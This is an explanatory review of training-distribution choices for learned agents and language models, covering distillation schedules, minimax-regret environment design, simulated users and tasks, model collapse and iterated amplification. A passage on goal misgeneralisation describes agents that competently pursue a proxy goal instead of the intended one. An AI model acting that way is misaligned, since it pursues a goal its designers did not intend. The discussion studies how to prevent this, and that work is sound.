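A 0.6-billion-parameter student averaged 38.5% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 27.8% when trained with on-policy distillation. Stronger students gained less, with an improvement of 1.9 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 0.8 for a 1.5-billion-parameter student that already had extensive training in reasoning. In the same experiments, speculative knowledge distillation beat on-policy distillation by only 0.5 points with the smallest student and trailed it by 2.6 with the 1.7-billion-parameter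 one, so its advantage depends on the setting.

When Shi and colleagues sampled from the mix $m_\gamma$ but left out their changes to the ordinary on-policy loss, they still got most of the improvement. Performance was best when the teacher's share of the mix was 0.1 and generally declined as that share grew, though text written entirely by the teacher still gave better results than text written entirely by the student.

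Although $\gamma$ is constant, the teacher's corrections become rarer as the student improves, because the probability of a rejection is $\gamma$ times the total variation distance between the student's and teacher's predictions. With $\gamma = 0.1$, if that distance falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the share of corrected tokens falls from 5% to 1%. The teacher's influence therefore declines gradually without a preset schedule. DRED has no equivalent because its generator stays fixed.

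Shi and colleagues tried two schedules as well. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.1 gave better results than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. But the falling schedule also used the teacher less throughout, and they do not report how it compared with a constant 0.1.

### Tests with matched amounts

Gao and colleagues ran the kind of control that the DRED experiments lack. Their teacher and student were copies of the same model, but the teacher also received advice about the task. Either the teacher or the student could write the history so far, and either could write the beginning of the current action, which gave four types of training example.

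When each type of example was used alone, training on a student's history followed by a teacher's action, as in DAgger, gave the highest success rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and environment. Examples written entirely by the student were the worst in all 12, but including a modest share of them improved a mixture.

Gao and colleagues then varied the timing while keeping the total amount of each type the same. Using more of the all-teacher examples at the start sped up initial learning, and postponing the all-student examples improved final performance on validation tasks. Making both changes outperformed the constant mixture. This is good evidence that timing itself can matter, at least for agents that distil from a better-informed copy of themselves.

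Other recent results are less favourable to a fixed timetable. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) compared keeping the share of teacher targets at one half with lowering it from 1 to 0, in a simulated steering problem with a known numerical solution. The constant share came closest to the correct success rate, within 0.21 percentage points, but the schedules differed little.

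The teacher's share can also depend on the student's uncertainty instead of the stage of training. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) compared a fixed coefficient of 0.1 with one that rose in proportion to the student's uncertainty about the next token and had about the same average. The fixed coefficient did worse when the training text was prepared in advance, evidently because the teacher's help was more useful where the student was uncertain.

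*Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) reversed the usual direction and improved accuracy by training students on their current text first, then returning to text from the untrained student. This suggests that the final stage does not always have to match the student's current behaviour. Switching once the gradients had settled worked better than switching after a fixed number of updates, by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points.

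The choice of loss affects how much the mix of student and teacher text matters. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied this mix under two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The forward version, which penalises the student for missing tokens the teacher considers likely, performed well across the whole range of mixes. The reverse version, which penalises the student for producing tokens the teacher considers unlikely, was more sensitive to the mix and worked better with student text.

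### Sampling the model's own histories

In use, sequence models and imitation learners continue from histories they generated themselves. A designer can sample these histories exactly by running the model, so there is no need to estimate their distribution from a few hundred examples. A schedule that ends on the student's own text therefore ends on the right prefixes for the available prompts, even though the student keeps changing.

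DRED's schedule moves in the other direction, from genuine mazes towards generated ones that only approximate the target. In scheduled sampling and on-policy distillation, the generated histories are the realistic ones, so the success of those methods is weak evidence for ending on generated mazes.

The same limit applies to the choice of prompts for language models. A student model can generate any number of answers to 1,000 training prompts, but those answers won't show what else users ask for.

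## When is it better to depart from the target distribution on purpose?

An agent that trains on the exact target distribution gets little practice on rare levels, even dangerous ones. If only one level in 1,000 contains a hazard, the agent may never learn to handle it. The average return hardly shows the problem, because when returns lie between 0 and 1, failing on every hazardous level lowers the average by at most 0.001.

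A designer may also have no reliable target to match. Suppose driving cautiously loses 1 point on every level, and driving normally loses 1,000 points on each dangerous level. Caution is better if more than one level in 1,000 is dangerous. But 512 examples with no dangerous level are compatible with any rate up to about 0.6%, so the designer can't tell from them which policy is better.

An agent that lacks practice on rare levels only needs to play them more often, and it can still judge its decisions by the true probabilities. A designer who doesn't know those probabilities needs a way to judge policies without them.

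### Minimax regret

Savage proposed such a criterion in 1951. It compares policies by their regret, the shortfall from the best possible return on a level. A minimax regret policy makes its largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \max_x \Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi', x) - V(\pi, x)\Big]$$

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with six policies and five levels. A return of 75 or more counts as success, and 0 is failure.

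| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

The best return on every level is 100, so A's regret is always 25, while every other policy has a regret of 100 on the level it fails. Minimax regret therefore selects A, the only policy that always succeeds. Maximising the average return never selects A, whatever the probabilities of the levels, because the averages of B to F have a mean of 80 and so at least one of them beats A's 75.

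Maximin, an older rule, selects the policy with the highest worst-case return, and it can be far too cautious. Suppose one policy earns 0 on each of two levels, and another earns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst return is 0 rather than −1. But the first policy's largest regret is 100, compared with 1 for the second.

Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every solvable level, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap between success and failure is larger than the variation within either. The result may not hold if the agent can act at random. An agent that picked one of B to F at random for each episode would average 80 on every level. Its expected regret would be 20, lower than A's, but it would fail one time in five.

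### PAIRED and its successors

Dennis and colleagues introduced the name unsupervised environment design for the automatic choice of level parameters to suit an agent's training. Their method, PAIRED, is a game between three networks. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to train, the antagonist is a second agent, and the adversary builds the levels. A round has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level, for example by placing the start, the goal and up to 50 walls in a maze.
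2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

Faster solutions earn a higher return, so the adversary does best with the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the levels have to get harder.

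The theoretical guarantee applies at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the adversary and antagonist also make the best joint choice against the protagonist, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy. Without that coordination, the protagonist is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the antagonist on every level. It could always copy the antagonist, so at equilibrium the adversary has no level where the antagonist does better. The protagonist can still perform poorly if the antagonist is weak.

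In tests on hand-designed mazes, agents trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained against an adversary that simply minimised their return. On another maze, the success rates were 18% and 0%. Agents trained by domain randomisation solved neither maze. However, Dennis and colleagues chose the training settings using similar hand-designed mazes, so they had some information about the kind of test to expect.

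Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025) point out in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* that training may never reach the equilibrium. Jiang found that PAIRED often produced simple tracks in a car-racing simulator that happened to favour the antagonist. Robust PLR and ACCEL avoid this problem by removing the antagonist and estimating regret from the agent's own results.

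Other successors extend the game beyond the choice of level. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a method for two-player games that chooses the level and the opponent together, because the level and the opponent that are each hardest on average do not always make the hardest pair. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies.

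### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from levels where that goal and the intended one lead to the same behaviour. Suppose we train a mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. When the cheese is elsewhere, it still navigates well but runs to the wrong place. This is goal misgeneralisation, and going to the corner is the proxy goal. A distinguishing level is one where an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly at the intended one.

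*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that training for average return can leave this fault in place. Real training stops short of the best possible average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, training stops within 0.02 of the best average, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop with this behavior. If 90% of levels in deployment are distinguishing and the mouse loses more than 0.5 on each, it loses more than 0.45 on average.

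A minimax regret policy does not have this weakness if the agent can see the whole level. Some policy then has zero regret on every level, so a policy within $\epsilon$ of the minimax optimum has regret of at most $\epsilon$ on every level, and therefore on any mix of levels. Conversely, any policy within $\epsilon$ of the best return under every possible distribution must be within $\epsilon$ of the minimax optimum.

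### How rare can distinguishing levels be?

The researchers tested this in three types of maze, each 13 tiles square and fully visible to the agent. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried having none and having only distinguishing levels. They then tested the agents on levels that were mostly distinguishing. The table shows roughly how large the share had to be for an agent trained with domain randomisation to learn the intended goal.

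| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they navigated competently to the proxy goal instead of the intended one.

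The researchers compared domain randomisation with robust PLR and ACCEL, which both favour levels with high estimated regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* notes that exact regret requires the optimal policy, which is unavailable in complex environments. One estimate therefore replaced the best possible return on a level with the highest return achieved so far. For comparison, another used the true best return, which an algorithm could calculate in these small mazes.

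When 1% of levels were distinguishing, every regret-based method learned the intended goal in Cheese in the Corner. ACCEL with the true best return was robust in all three tasks, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Once such a level entered its buffer, ACCEL could make many similar ones by editing it. Robust PLR can only replay the distinguishing levels it samples. With the sampled estimate of regret, it was the least robust of these methods overall.

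ACCEL failed in Keys and Chests when it had to estimate the best return from experience, and did worse than domain randomisation. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, the agent was unlikely to achieve a high return by chance, so ACCEL underestimated how much better the agent could do. A search for high-regret levels can therefore miss the levels where the agent has the most to learn.

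The search must also be able to reach distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so no method could learn the intended goal when the share of distinguishing levels was zero. In a further test, edits could move the cheese anywhere, and ACCEL then learned the intended goal even when the share was zero.

The required share depends on how prominent the proxy goal is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input showed the dish's position in six layers and the cheese's in one. When each had one layer, even domain randomisation was fairly robust with small shares. Longer training also helped, but at the lowest shares, domain randomisation did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

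The researchers also tried maximin training, which favours levels with low returns. For most training distributions, about 80% of the buffer in Cheese in the Corner consisted of mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese, and the agents failed to learn even ordinary levels.

These results support regret-based training when the mix of levels may change, or when mistakes on rare levels matter more than mistakes on common ones. If the share of distinguishing levels in use stayed at 1%, and all mistakes counted equally, a mouse that ignored the cheese would lose at most 1% of the maximum return. But designers often can't rule out a change, and a generator fitted to mazes with the cheese in the corner would probably keep putting it there.

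### Levels with incompatible rules

Garcin and colleagues object that the set of all solvable levels includes some whose rules conflict with the target's, so a guarantee over the whole set may concern the wrong task. This problem arises in the moss-and-lava mazes, where the agent can't tell which rule applies, but not in the cheese mazes, where the agent sees everything and going to the cheese is always right.

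Suppose the agent reaches a fork where the goal is on the mossy side in 80% of target mazes. It earns 1 for choosing the correct side and 0 for the other. If it follows moss with probability $m$, its regret is $1-m$ when the goal is on the mossy side and $m$ when it is not. The larger of these two regrets is smallest at $m = 0.5$, so the minimax regret policy chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average. Always following moss would earn an average of 0.8 in the target mazes.

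That calculation did not use the 80% figure. Removing every out-of-context level would not change the answer either, because the target family itself contains mazes of both kinds and minimax regret does not depend on how common each kind is.

The 2025 work on goal misgeneralisation includes a weaker guarantee for agents that cannot see the whole level. The return on the target distribution is at least

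$$\text{best possible return} - \epsilon - g$$

where $g$ is the minimax regret over all levels minus the lowest average regret that any policy can achieve on the target distribution. At the fork, the minimax regret is 0.5. Always following moss has an average regret of 0.2, which is the lowest possible. So $g$ is 0.3, exactly the difference between 0.8 and 0.5.

Conflicting levels can also stop the agent from learning other levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical but have the goal in opposite arms. The correct arm gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1, so an agent that guesses averages 0 and has a regret of 1. Regret on ordinary mazes is at most 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will keep choosing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and may never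 offer the ordinary ones.

Selecting levels by learnability, as *Dreaming in Code* does, would not avoid this trap, because an agent that guesses succeeds half the time, which gives the highest possible learnability score. Teoh and colleagues instead combine regret with a novelty score, which favours levels that lead the agent into unfamiliar situations.

Beukman and colleagues propose solving the game in stages. After the agent reaches a minimax regret policy, the algorithm fixes the agent's behaviour in every history that can occur in the highest-regret levels. It then minimises the worst regret on the remaining levels, and repeats. The agent keeps its original guarantee and can improve in the ordinary mazes. But this would not help at the mossy fork, because the history there is the same whichever side the goal is on, so the agent's random choice would remain fixed.

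Telling the agent which rule applies removes the conflict. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) generates tasks and levels together and gives the policy a description of each task. Most random pairs of task and level were impossible, such as a task to open a red door in a level without doors. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost none of the test problems, while those trained with versions of robust PLR and ACCEL did far better. The agents in the moss-and-lava mazes had no such description, and methods that ignored the target did badly there.

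### Hard cases and true probabilities

Extra practice on a hazard distorts the agent's decisions only when it must act before it knows whether the hazard is there. The driver in the earlier example loses 1 point by driving cautiously, or 1,000 by driving normally on a dangerous level. If the true rate of danger is 1 in 10,000, driving normally loses 0.1 points on average. If the curriculum raises the rate to 1 in 10, driving normally loses 100 points on average in training, so the agent learns to be cautious. In use, it then loses 0.9 points more per level than if it drove normally. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, would let the agent practise on many dangerous levels while still judging each decision by the true rate.

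But SAMPLR needs the true rate of dangerous levels. If the designer assumes 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is 6 in 1,000, the agent drives normally and loses an average of 6 points per level, when driving cautiously would lose 1. Always driving cautiously has a regret of at most 1 whatever the rate, whereas driving normally has a regret of 999 on a dangerous level.

Minimax regret is useful here because unnecessary caution does little harm and a missed danger does a great deal. At the mossy fork, the two mistakes are equally bad, so protecting against both means ignoring a good clue. A designer with even a rough estimate that following the moss is usually correct should use that estimate.

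Training for minimax regret doesn't require knowing how likely each level is, but the simulator must be able to produce every kind of level that matters in use and must reward the intended behaviour even in unusual ones. The agent must also be able to distinguish levels that call for different actions, or the designer must accept a compromise between them. Matching the target distribution requires known probabilities or representative examples. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that environment design may be unnecessary when a designer has an accurate model of the test environment or can list all the important cases.

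A possible compromise is to search for high regret only among levels that resemble the examples, as Wang and colleagues did with their wheeled robot. This excludes many implausible levels. But it may also exclude a distinguishing level that the examples lack, and it still does not preserve the target's proportions.

Designers can also search for hard cases separately from training. Samvelyan's MADRID searches simulated football for situations where a trained team does much worse than a reference policy. It divides the pitch into 160 areas and keeps the worst situations it finds with the ball in each area. Someone who knows how the system will be used can then decide which situations are realistic enough to add to training.

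## What happens when language models are trained on generated tasks?

A language-model agent carries out requests by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking database, and often by asking the user questions. When developers train such an agent by reinforcement learning, a level consists of a task, the tools' responses and a user. The target distribution covers the requests people will make after release. Developers have only partial evidence about it, mainly logs of conversations with earlier models. People may also ask different things of a more capable agent.

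Other language models can now generate every part of a level. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) used one model with 8 billion parameters to write the tasks, play the user, simulate the tools and judge the results. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on generated agent tasks alone improved results on other benchmarks. Cost is one reason to simulate. *ZeroSearch* (2025) trains agents on a simulated search engine. The roughly 64,000 searches in a training run would have cost $587 through a commercial search service, compared with $71 of computing for the largest simulator.

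### How generated requests differ from real ones

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared generated questions about a collection of documents with questions that prospective users wrote in a survey. The generator spread its questions across the whole collection, while people mostly asked about a few practical matters, such as class schedules and exam deadlines. Returning the five most requested pages for every question scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the generated ones. Nearly half of the real questions needed live information or a refusal. The generated questions were always answerable, because a model had written them from the documents.

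A generator's output can be too uniform as well as too varied. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) found that simulated developers concentrated on a few common operations, while real developers also performed many rare ones.

Some generators are not designed to produce tasks in realistic proportions. *GenEnv* (2025) trains the simulator alongside the agent and rewards the simulator for tasks that match the agent's current ability. As with regret-based level design, a task can earn a high reward whether or not anyone would ask for it.

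### Training on simulated experience

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) introduced DreamGym, which replaces the environment with a language model trained on recorded steps from that environment. Given the task, the history and the agent's latest action, this model reasons about what would happen and outputs the next state and a reward.

The same model writes new versions of the existing tasks on which the agent's results vary most between attempts. If success earns 1 and failure 0, this variance is the task's learnability score. A cap on the share of generated tasks in each round keeps the original tasks in the training data, much as DRED guarantees a minimum of genuine mazes.

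The table gives success rates, in percent, for an agent with 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks: an online shop, household tasks and a set of websites.

| Training | Steps in the benchmark's environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's environment only | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
| Simulation only | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
| Simulation, then the benchmark's environment | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

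The experiments covered three agents and two learning algorithms. On WebShop and ALFWorld, simulation alone did worse than the benchmark's environment in 10 of 12 comparisons, but simulation followed by 5,000 steps in that environment did better in 9 of 12. On WebArena, where ordinary reinforcement learning barely works, both simulated versions always did better. (The paper's text puts simulation-trained agents above 30% there, but its table lists 9.1% to 14.5%.)

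The zero in the table does not count the recorded steps used to train the simulator. WebShop is itself an artificial shop, so these results measure transfer from one simulation to another. Training switches from simulated to benchmark experience all at once. The main results do not include agents trained on a constant mix, in the reverse order, or on the 5,000 steps alone, so they do not show how much the order contributed.

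A simulator can also be useful because it is unrealistic. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained search agents in invented worlds, where the agent could not answer from memory. The simulated search results left out part of each answer, so the agent had to open full pages. Over 60 training steps, it went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while an agent trained with a live search engine went from 2.5 to 1.5. On real searches, the agent trained in simulation scored 50.3 and the one trained with live search scored 45.6.

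Training agents that use software tools in a plain simulation did not improve their score on a test with real tools, which went from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 when the simulator was instructed to inject errors and withhold results. But those instructions also specified how the tools should respond and what state they should end in, so a more accurate simulation may explain part of the gain.

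### Do assistants trained on simulated users suit people?

Most simulated users are language models instructed to play a person. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants trained with simulated users work better for real people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. During training, the assistant talks with a simulated user for up to five exchanges, and two other models then score the conversation. The simulator is given the user's goal, but the assistant receives only the messages. The user's intention is therefore an aleatoric parameter, at least at first, and the assistant has to learn what people who write a certain message usually want.

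Suh and colleagues changed only the user simulator, keeping the judges, the learning algorithm and the initial assistant the same. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play the user. Another was the same model after further training on the users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with AI models. They then asked 283 people to write a piece such as a blog post with two assistants side by side and to choose the better response at each turn.

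| Assistant's training | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the fine-tuned user | People's preference over the initial assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial assistant | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| With the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| With the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people liked the assistant no better than before. Suh and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift. The role-playing user was cooperative and predictable, so the assistant had little practice with vague or confusing messages. The assistant's disadvantage with the fine-tuned user also grew as conversations went on.

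On a separate test built from real conversations, using a larger role-playing model did not significantly improve results. But increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the initial assistant from 67.9% to 75.0%. A more capable generator seems to help only if something ties it to the target distribution.

Fine-tuning the simulator made the most difference in creative writing and no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on understanding the user. The assistants had only 3 billion parameters, and the study with people covered only writing. Each assistant trained with one fixed simulator. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant's behaviour changes, which is hard to guarantee when the recorded users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

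### An easier version of customer service

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much simulators differ from people in customer service. They had 451 people act as airline or retail customers in 165 tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2 in every case, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

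This is partly because simulated customers gave complete information at the start and rarely complained. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% were short, compared with 1.0% of those from the model GPT-4o, and 15.3% were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. On an overall index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

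Fine-tuning on real conversations did not help here. UserLM-8B, whose design Suh and colleagues followed for their better simulator, scored only 62.0. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such specialised models are bad at following the complex instructions in these tasks. Its training data may also have come from the wrong distribution, since people asking a chatbot for help with writing behave differently from customers changing a flight.

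Better simulators may reduce this problem. *OdysSim* (2026) trained models on many kinds of human behaviour and tested them on the same benchmark, which was unlike their training data. Its 8-billion-parameter model nearly matched people in how it reacted to the agent. Correcting a simulator with instructions is harder. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator how people differ from models, some of its habits became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

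Zhou and colleagues tested a finished agent, so their results do not show what training with such users would do. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents with simulated users and found that the agents can overfit to the simulator. Training with a nearly deterministic user produced higher training reward than training with a more random one, but the agent's performance with a different simulator rose and then fell. With the more random user, that performance stayed stable or kept improving. The harm from the nearly deterministic user therefore appeared late in training, unlike the early harm that Garcin and colleagues report for mazes.

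Training agents with difficult users may not be enough. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), some agents trained with users who left out information. On one benchmark, the small agents in this group lost less performance when users became less forthcoming, but only because they had scored lower with cooperative users. Testing agents with many simulated users also doesn't replace testing them with people. *MIMESIS* (2026) evaluated its agents on nine simulated users and warns that simulators from different model families may share the same biases.

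### How much generated data is too much?

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the ratio of generated to real training data. After peaking, success fell to 5% below that of training on real data alone when the ratio reached about 9.4 for generated environments (about 90% of the data), 3.4 for generated tasks (77%) and 1.4 for generated trajectories (58%), which are records of an agent's steps.

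The proposed explanation is that external facts constrain some kinds of data more than others. For example, a generated task only needs a reward that a program can check, so its difficulty can drift. However, this test used only one generation method for each kind of data, so the differences may partly reflect the methods.

*Agent-R²* (2026) isolated the effect of generated files by building 1,000 pairs of office tasks, with real files attached to one version and model-written files attached to the other. An agent trained on the tasks with real files scored 43.3 on GDPval, a test of professional work, and one trained on the tasks with generated files scored 41.4. The expert demonstrations for the real files also used about 2.5 times as many tool calls, which suggests that the generated files made the work too simple.

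*ZeroSearch* does test a gradual schedule, though it mixes two kinds of generated data and no real data. A fine-tuned language model plays the search engine and can return either useful documents or noisy ones that don't contain the answer. The probability of a noisy document at step $i$ of $m$ is

$$p_i = p_s + \frac{4^{i/m}-1}{3}\,(p_e - p_s)$$

which rises slowly at first, from $p_s$ to $p_e$. The comparison kept the probability at 0.5 throughout. The schedule won with both models tested, by 34.47 to 32.59 for Qwen-2.5-3B and by 36.07 to 34.84 for LLaMA-3.2-3B.

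However, the schedules also used less noise. For Qwen, the probability rose from 0 to 0.25, and averaging the formula over the run gives about 0.10, a fifth of the constant level. For LLaMA, it rose from 0.25 to 0.5, with an average of about 0.35. Timing and amount therefore changed together, as they did in the comparison of EL-DRED with ACCEL-D. Gao and colleagues separated the two in their distillation experiments, where moving the student's own examples later raised final success by 2.0 to 2.9 points. None of these studies of generated tasks or users ran a comparable test with real and generated levels.

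### Generators trained on their own output

DRED fits its generator once, to real mazes. But language models increasingly train on web text that earlier models wrote, and DreamGym creates new tasks by varying earlier ones, which can include tasks it generated itself. If this cycle repeats without any real data, the generated data becomes less varied with each generation, which researchers call model collapse.

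A small example shows why. Suppose the generator is a normal distribution, and each generation estimates its mean and variance by maximum likelihood from $n$ samples of the previous one. The samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the estimated variance is too low by a factor of $1 - 1/n$ on average. After $t$ generations,

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \Big(1 - \frac1n\Big)^t \sigma_0^2$$

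With 10 samples per generation, the average variance falls to 35% of its original value after 10 generations and to 0.5% after 50. With 500 samples, the average variance takes about 346 generations to halve. Multiplying each variance estimate by $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of samples per generation, keeps the average constant, but only because the variance grows very large in a few runs. In a typical run, it still shrinks towards zero.

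Rare kinds of data disappear faster. A kind of level that makes up 1/1000 of the target will probably be missing from 512 samples. If the next generator copies the frequencies in its sample, neither it nor any later generator can produce that kind again.

Real data can stop the decline. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of each generation's samples comes fresh from the true distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected variance of the next generation is then

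$$\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\big[\alpha\sigma^2 + (1-\alpha)\sigma_t^2\big] + \alpha(1-\alpha)(\mu_t-\mu)^2$$

The last term accounts for the extra spread in the samples when the real and generated means differ. If 10% of the samples in each generation are real, the average variance no longer falls to zero. It settles at about 64% of the true value with 10 samples per generation, and at about 99% with 500.

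Models more complex than a normal distribution may need a larger share of real data. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) reviews the earlier results. In experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, mixing in 10% of the original data in each round of training slowed the degradation but did not prevent it. Bertrand and colleagues proved that retraining is stable if the first model is close enough to the true distribution and the share of real data is large enough. Near the true distribution, enough real data pulls each new model back towards it, but a bad first model may start too far away for this to work. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed for linear models that keeping all the original data prevents collapse, while replacing it with generated data does not.

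### A theorem about the real share

Wang, Niu and Li analyse a loop in which every round adds fresh real data and new generated data, keeps everything from earlier rounds and trains a new generator on the total. The real share of each round's new data is $\alpha$. They assume that the same training method, given only $n$ real examples, would reach an error of at most a constant times $n^{-p}$, where $p$ is the baseline rate. Their theorem states that after $t$ rounds

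$$d(\hat P_t, P_0) \lesssim t^{-\min\{p,\,\alpha\}}$$

where $d$ is a distance such as total variation, $P_0$ is the true distribution and $\hat P_t$ is the generator. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors, and a logarithmic factor appears when $p$ equals $\alpha$.

The limit of $\alpha$ arises because old mistakes stay in the data. If past errors fell as $s^{-q}$ over rounds $s$, their average over $t$ rounds is about $t^{-q}/(1-q)$, which is larger than the latest error because the early generators were worse. Only a share $1-\alpha$ of the data comes from generators, so they contribute an error of about

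$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}\,t^{-q}$$

to the next one. The error can keep falling at rate $q$ only if this fraction is at most 1, which means that $q$ cannot exceed $\alpha$.

Progress can be very slow when the share of real data is low. Suppose the baseline rate is 1/2. Halving the error bound then takes four times as many rounds if the real share is above one half, 16 times as many if it is 1/4, and about 1,000 times as many if it is 1/10.

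Generated data never improves the rate in this theorem. A developer who could identify the real examples and train only on them would get the baseline rate, regardless of what share of the data was real. The result is reassuring when generated data can't be filtered out, but it isn't a reason to add more. It also depends on a continuing supply of real data, which DRED's designer lacks.

The real data must also come from the right distribution. Wang and colleagues show that if the data is always biased in the same way, the generator converges to the biased distribution. For example, requests from early adopters would make a generator steadily better at imitating early adopters. If the bias shrinks over time, the generator can still reach the true distribution, but no faster than the bias disappears.

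### Iterated amplification

In some training schemes, nobody can collect examples of the later inputs because the system that would produce them doesn't exist yet. One such scheme is iterated amplification, a proposal for overseeing models on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. A person splits a hard question into easier sub-questions, the model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer itself, which should let it help with harder questions in the next round.

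Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei set out a training procedure in their 2018 paper *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Four processes run at the same time:

1. A person answers sampled questions with the model's help, and the system records which sub-questions the person asks and how they combine the answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's decisions.
3. This imitator works with the main model to answer many more questions.
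4. The main model learns to produce those answers in one step.

The scheme needs no external reward, but mistakes can build up. If a combined answer depends on two sub-answers and the model gets 1% of sub-questions wrong, up to 2% of combined answers may be wrong. If each new model copies the mistakes of the last, this bound doubles every round and reaches 32% after five. Errors could exceed the bound if the model does worse on new sub-questions than on familiar ones.

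The 2018 experiments used algorithmic problems, with a program in place of the person. One problem was to apply a permutation to an item many times. To apply it 16 times, the program can query the model for the result of applying it 8 times, then repeat the query on that result. The model learned to solve such problems without seeing the correct answers in training. However, these sub-questions were smaller versions of the original questions, so the researchers could sample them in advance, which they couldn't do with open-ended questions.

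In a forum discussion of amplification, one participant described the scheme as a chain in which each version passes questions it cannot answer to the version before it, ending with a human. Each version needs a detector for unusual questions to determine when to pass one on. The objection was that developers cannot train the detector on questions that will arise many rounds later, because they do not yet know what those questions will be.

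The reply disputed the description, saying that earlier versions are not a more robust fallback and that the main mechanism is breaking a problem into simpler pieces. After enough steps, an unfamiliar question should become a set of familiar ones. But the reply agreed that the distribution shifts as amplification proceeds, and that the developer needs a guarantee about a distribution that nobody can sample from. It called this hard, though significantly easier than the full problem.

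A generator fitted to today's questions would not provide that guarantee. Increasing the difficulty gradually might help, because each round's sub-questions would then resemble those from the previous round. But the last round's questions would still be unavailable at the start.

In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of the idea by having language models split questions into sub-questions and answer them separately. This made the models' stated reasoning a more faithful account of how they reached their answers. The researchers did not train the models on the combined answers, so the distribution could not shift over successive rounds.

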